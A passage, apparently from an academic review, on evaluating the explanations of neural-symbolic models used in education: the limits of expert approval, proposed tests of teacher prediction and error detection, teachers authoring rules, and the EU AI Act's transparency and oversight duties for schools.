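Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that designers could build in the knowledge that self-assessment is a better indicator of a pupil's metacognition than how the pupil structures information. If a trained model then ranks self-assessment first, an expert will probably approve, but the ranking may only repeat what the designer put in.

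Such approval may be only weak evidence that a network uses its constructs. In an invented example, half of all networks built from expert rules use their constructs and the other half mostly bypass them. Experts approve 95 per cent of the explanations from the first half and 85 per cent of those from the second, because the names and rules look much the same. Approval then raises the probability that a network uses its constructs from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or 53 per cent. Approval can be informative only if experts approve faithful explanations much more often than unfaithful ones.

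Researchers could measure this directly by showing experts a mix of explanations of the trained network, the same network before training, and a network trained on randomly shuffled results. If experts rated all three kinds about equally, their approval would reflect the design. The false chart in Swamy and colleagues' interviews served a similar purpose. Without it, the study would have reported only that some educators preferred SHAP and others LIME.

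Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. Towell and Shavlik's DNA network stopped using the "conformation" that the original rules required, a change that could not have been copied from the rules. An expert who objects to an explanation may have found a fault in the model, a fault in the record or a gap in the theory. An evaluation that reports only average approval leaves out these objections.

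### Asking teachers to predict the model

It is better to ask teachers what the model will predict for a pupil than whether they agree with its explanation, because the first question has a right answer. Teachers could replace the language models that served as observers in Mayne and colleagues' test, guessing the model's predictions first without an explanation and then with one.

This would also allow a fair comparison between levels. For AutoThinking, one group of teachers could receive the coarse rule, which is right for 20 of the 32 on-off combinations, and a second group could receive the two short rules that are right for all 32. A third group could receive the full table of weights, which is enough to work out the answer but would take most people a long time to use. The best level for teachers may therefore be an intermediate one.

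The test should include pupils for whom the constructs and the unnamed units lead to different predictions. If every pupil is good at everything or bad at everything, a teacher can predict the model's output without understanding how the model works.

XIA could run this test simply by also asking teachers what they expect to happen before they change an answer. The interviews suggest that teachers would find this hard at first. One participant said it was difficult to grasp why the estimate sometimes moved so much, and another was unsure what had changed after entering a different estimate. Both had access to the explanations, so people may be unable to anticipate what the model will do even when they can see and manipulate an explanation.

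A second useful test would measure whether teachers notice errors. Researchers could change a correct answer to a wrong one in some records, or swap the names of two constructs, and count how many errors teachers catch with each kind of explanation. According to the table of levels above, teachers should catch the changed answers more often than the swapped names. If a fluent summary made teachers catch fewer of either, that would be direct evidence of over-trust.

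### Teachers as authors of rules

Teachers could also contribute earlier, while the model is being designed. Hooshyar and colleagues argue that conventional machine learning gives teachers few ways to do this because it has no explicit place for what they know. A neural-symbolic system, they suggest, could accept knowledge about causes, theories of how constructs relate, the importance of particular measures, and how measures interact. Their paper does not test this with teachers, so the possibilities below are mostly designs rather than reports from classrooms.

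The simplest way for teachers to contribute is to list the skills each question requires. Models like the one in XIA depend on this information, and Wei and colleagues note that teachers can help write it. The task uses ordinary professional knowledge, and teachers can check one another's entries. If two teachers disagree about whether a word problem tests fractions or reading, the designers learn something about the question before the model produces any estimates.

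Teachers could also adjust existing rules. A teacher who thinks two correct answers in a row are too few for Responsible-DKT's "mastered" label could ask for four. The developer would then retrain the model and compare its predictions with the original's.

Editing a KBANN is harder. Suppose a teacher objects that collecting small cheeses is not a skill in computational thinking. A developer can remove the link from small cheese to "skills" by fixing its weight at zero. But cheese could still affect the predictions through the network's unnamed units, and retraining might strengthen those links. The coarse explanation would then look more plausible, while the predictions could depend on cheese as much as before. Developers who remove a link therefore also have to check whether the network as a whole still relies on that input.

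Rules are easiest for staff to take over when their own institution sets them. *Aurora* (Lugones, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuro-symbolic system that advises university students on which courses to take. A database selects the possible courses, a logic program removes those that break rules on prerequisites or credit limits, and a language model puts the permitted plan into words. If the university changes a prerequisite, staff can update the catalogue and the logic program will apply the new rule. Unlike a teacher judging a rule about the causes of motivation, the staff also have final authority over whether the rule is right.

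Lugones and colleagues tested Aurora on 20 questions in a simulation. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.93 to those written by experts, compared with 0.68 for a language model without the catalogue and rules. Agreement with experts is better evidence here than for a KBANN, because the catalogue determines whether a plan is allowed. But an answer can be very similar to an expert's and still include a forbidden course, so a count of broken rules would be more useful to an adviser. Lugones and colleagues also did not test whether advisers would notice a bad plan from its explanation.

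Zapata-Rivera and Arslan describe systems in which users can reject or change an explanation and the model learns from their response. This could correct real errors. But if teachers reject accurate explanations because they are unwelcome, such as one showing that the model depends on gender, the system may learn to offer more agreeable ones. It would be safer to ask why the teacher objects, then correct the data if a record is wrong, change a rule if it is unsound, or test the model if the explanation merely seems unlikely.

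When teachers write the rules, different teachers should judge the resulting explanations. Those who wrote the rules will recognise their own ideas in an explanation, so their approval is even weaker evidence than that of other experts.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when schools use it for purposes such as deciding admissions, evaluating learning or detecting cheating in tests. Bellas, Ooge and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI in education* (2025) that the Act does not explicitly require AI to be explainable. It does require transparency and human oversight, and it gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions.

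Providers must design a high-risk system so that a school can interpret its output, and must supply instructions that describe its limitations. The people who oversee it must be able to disregard or reverse its results, and the Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system. The Act does not say that a built-in explanation is enough to meet these duties. Educators often chose a false explanation in the interviews, so a school would be unwise to treat a teacher's approval of an explanation as effective oversight.

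The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in educational systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. Whether the duties bind a school in December 2026 depends on the final form of that amendment, so schools and providers should check the current consolidated text of the Act.
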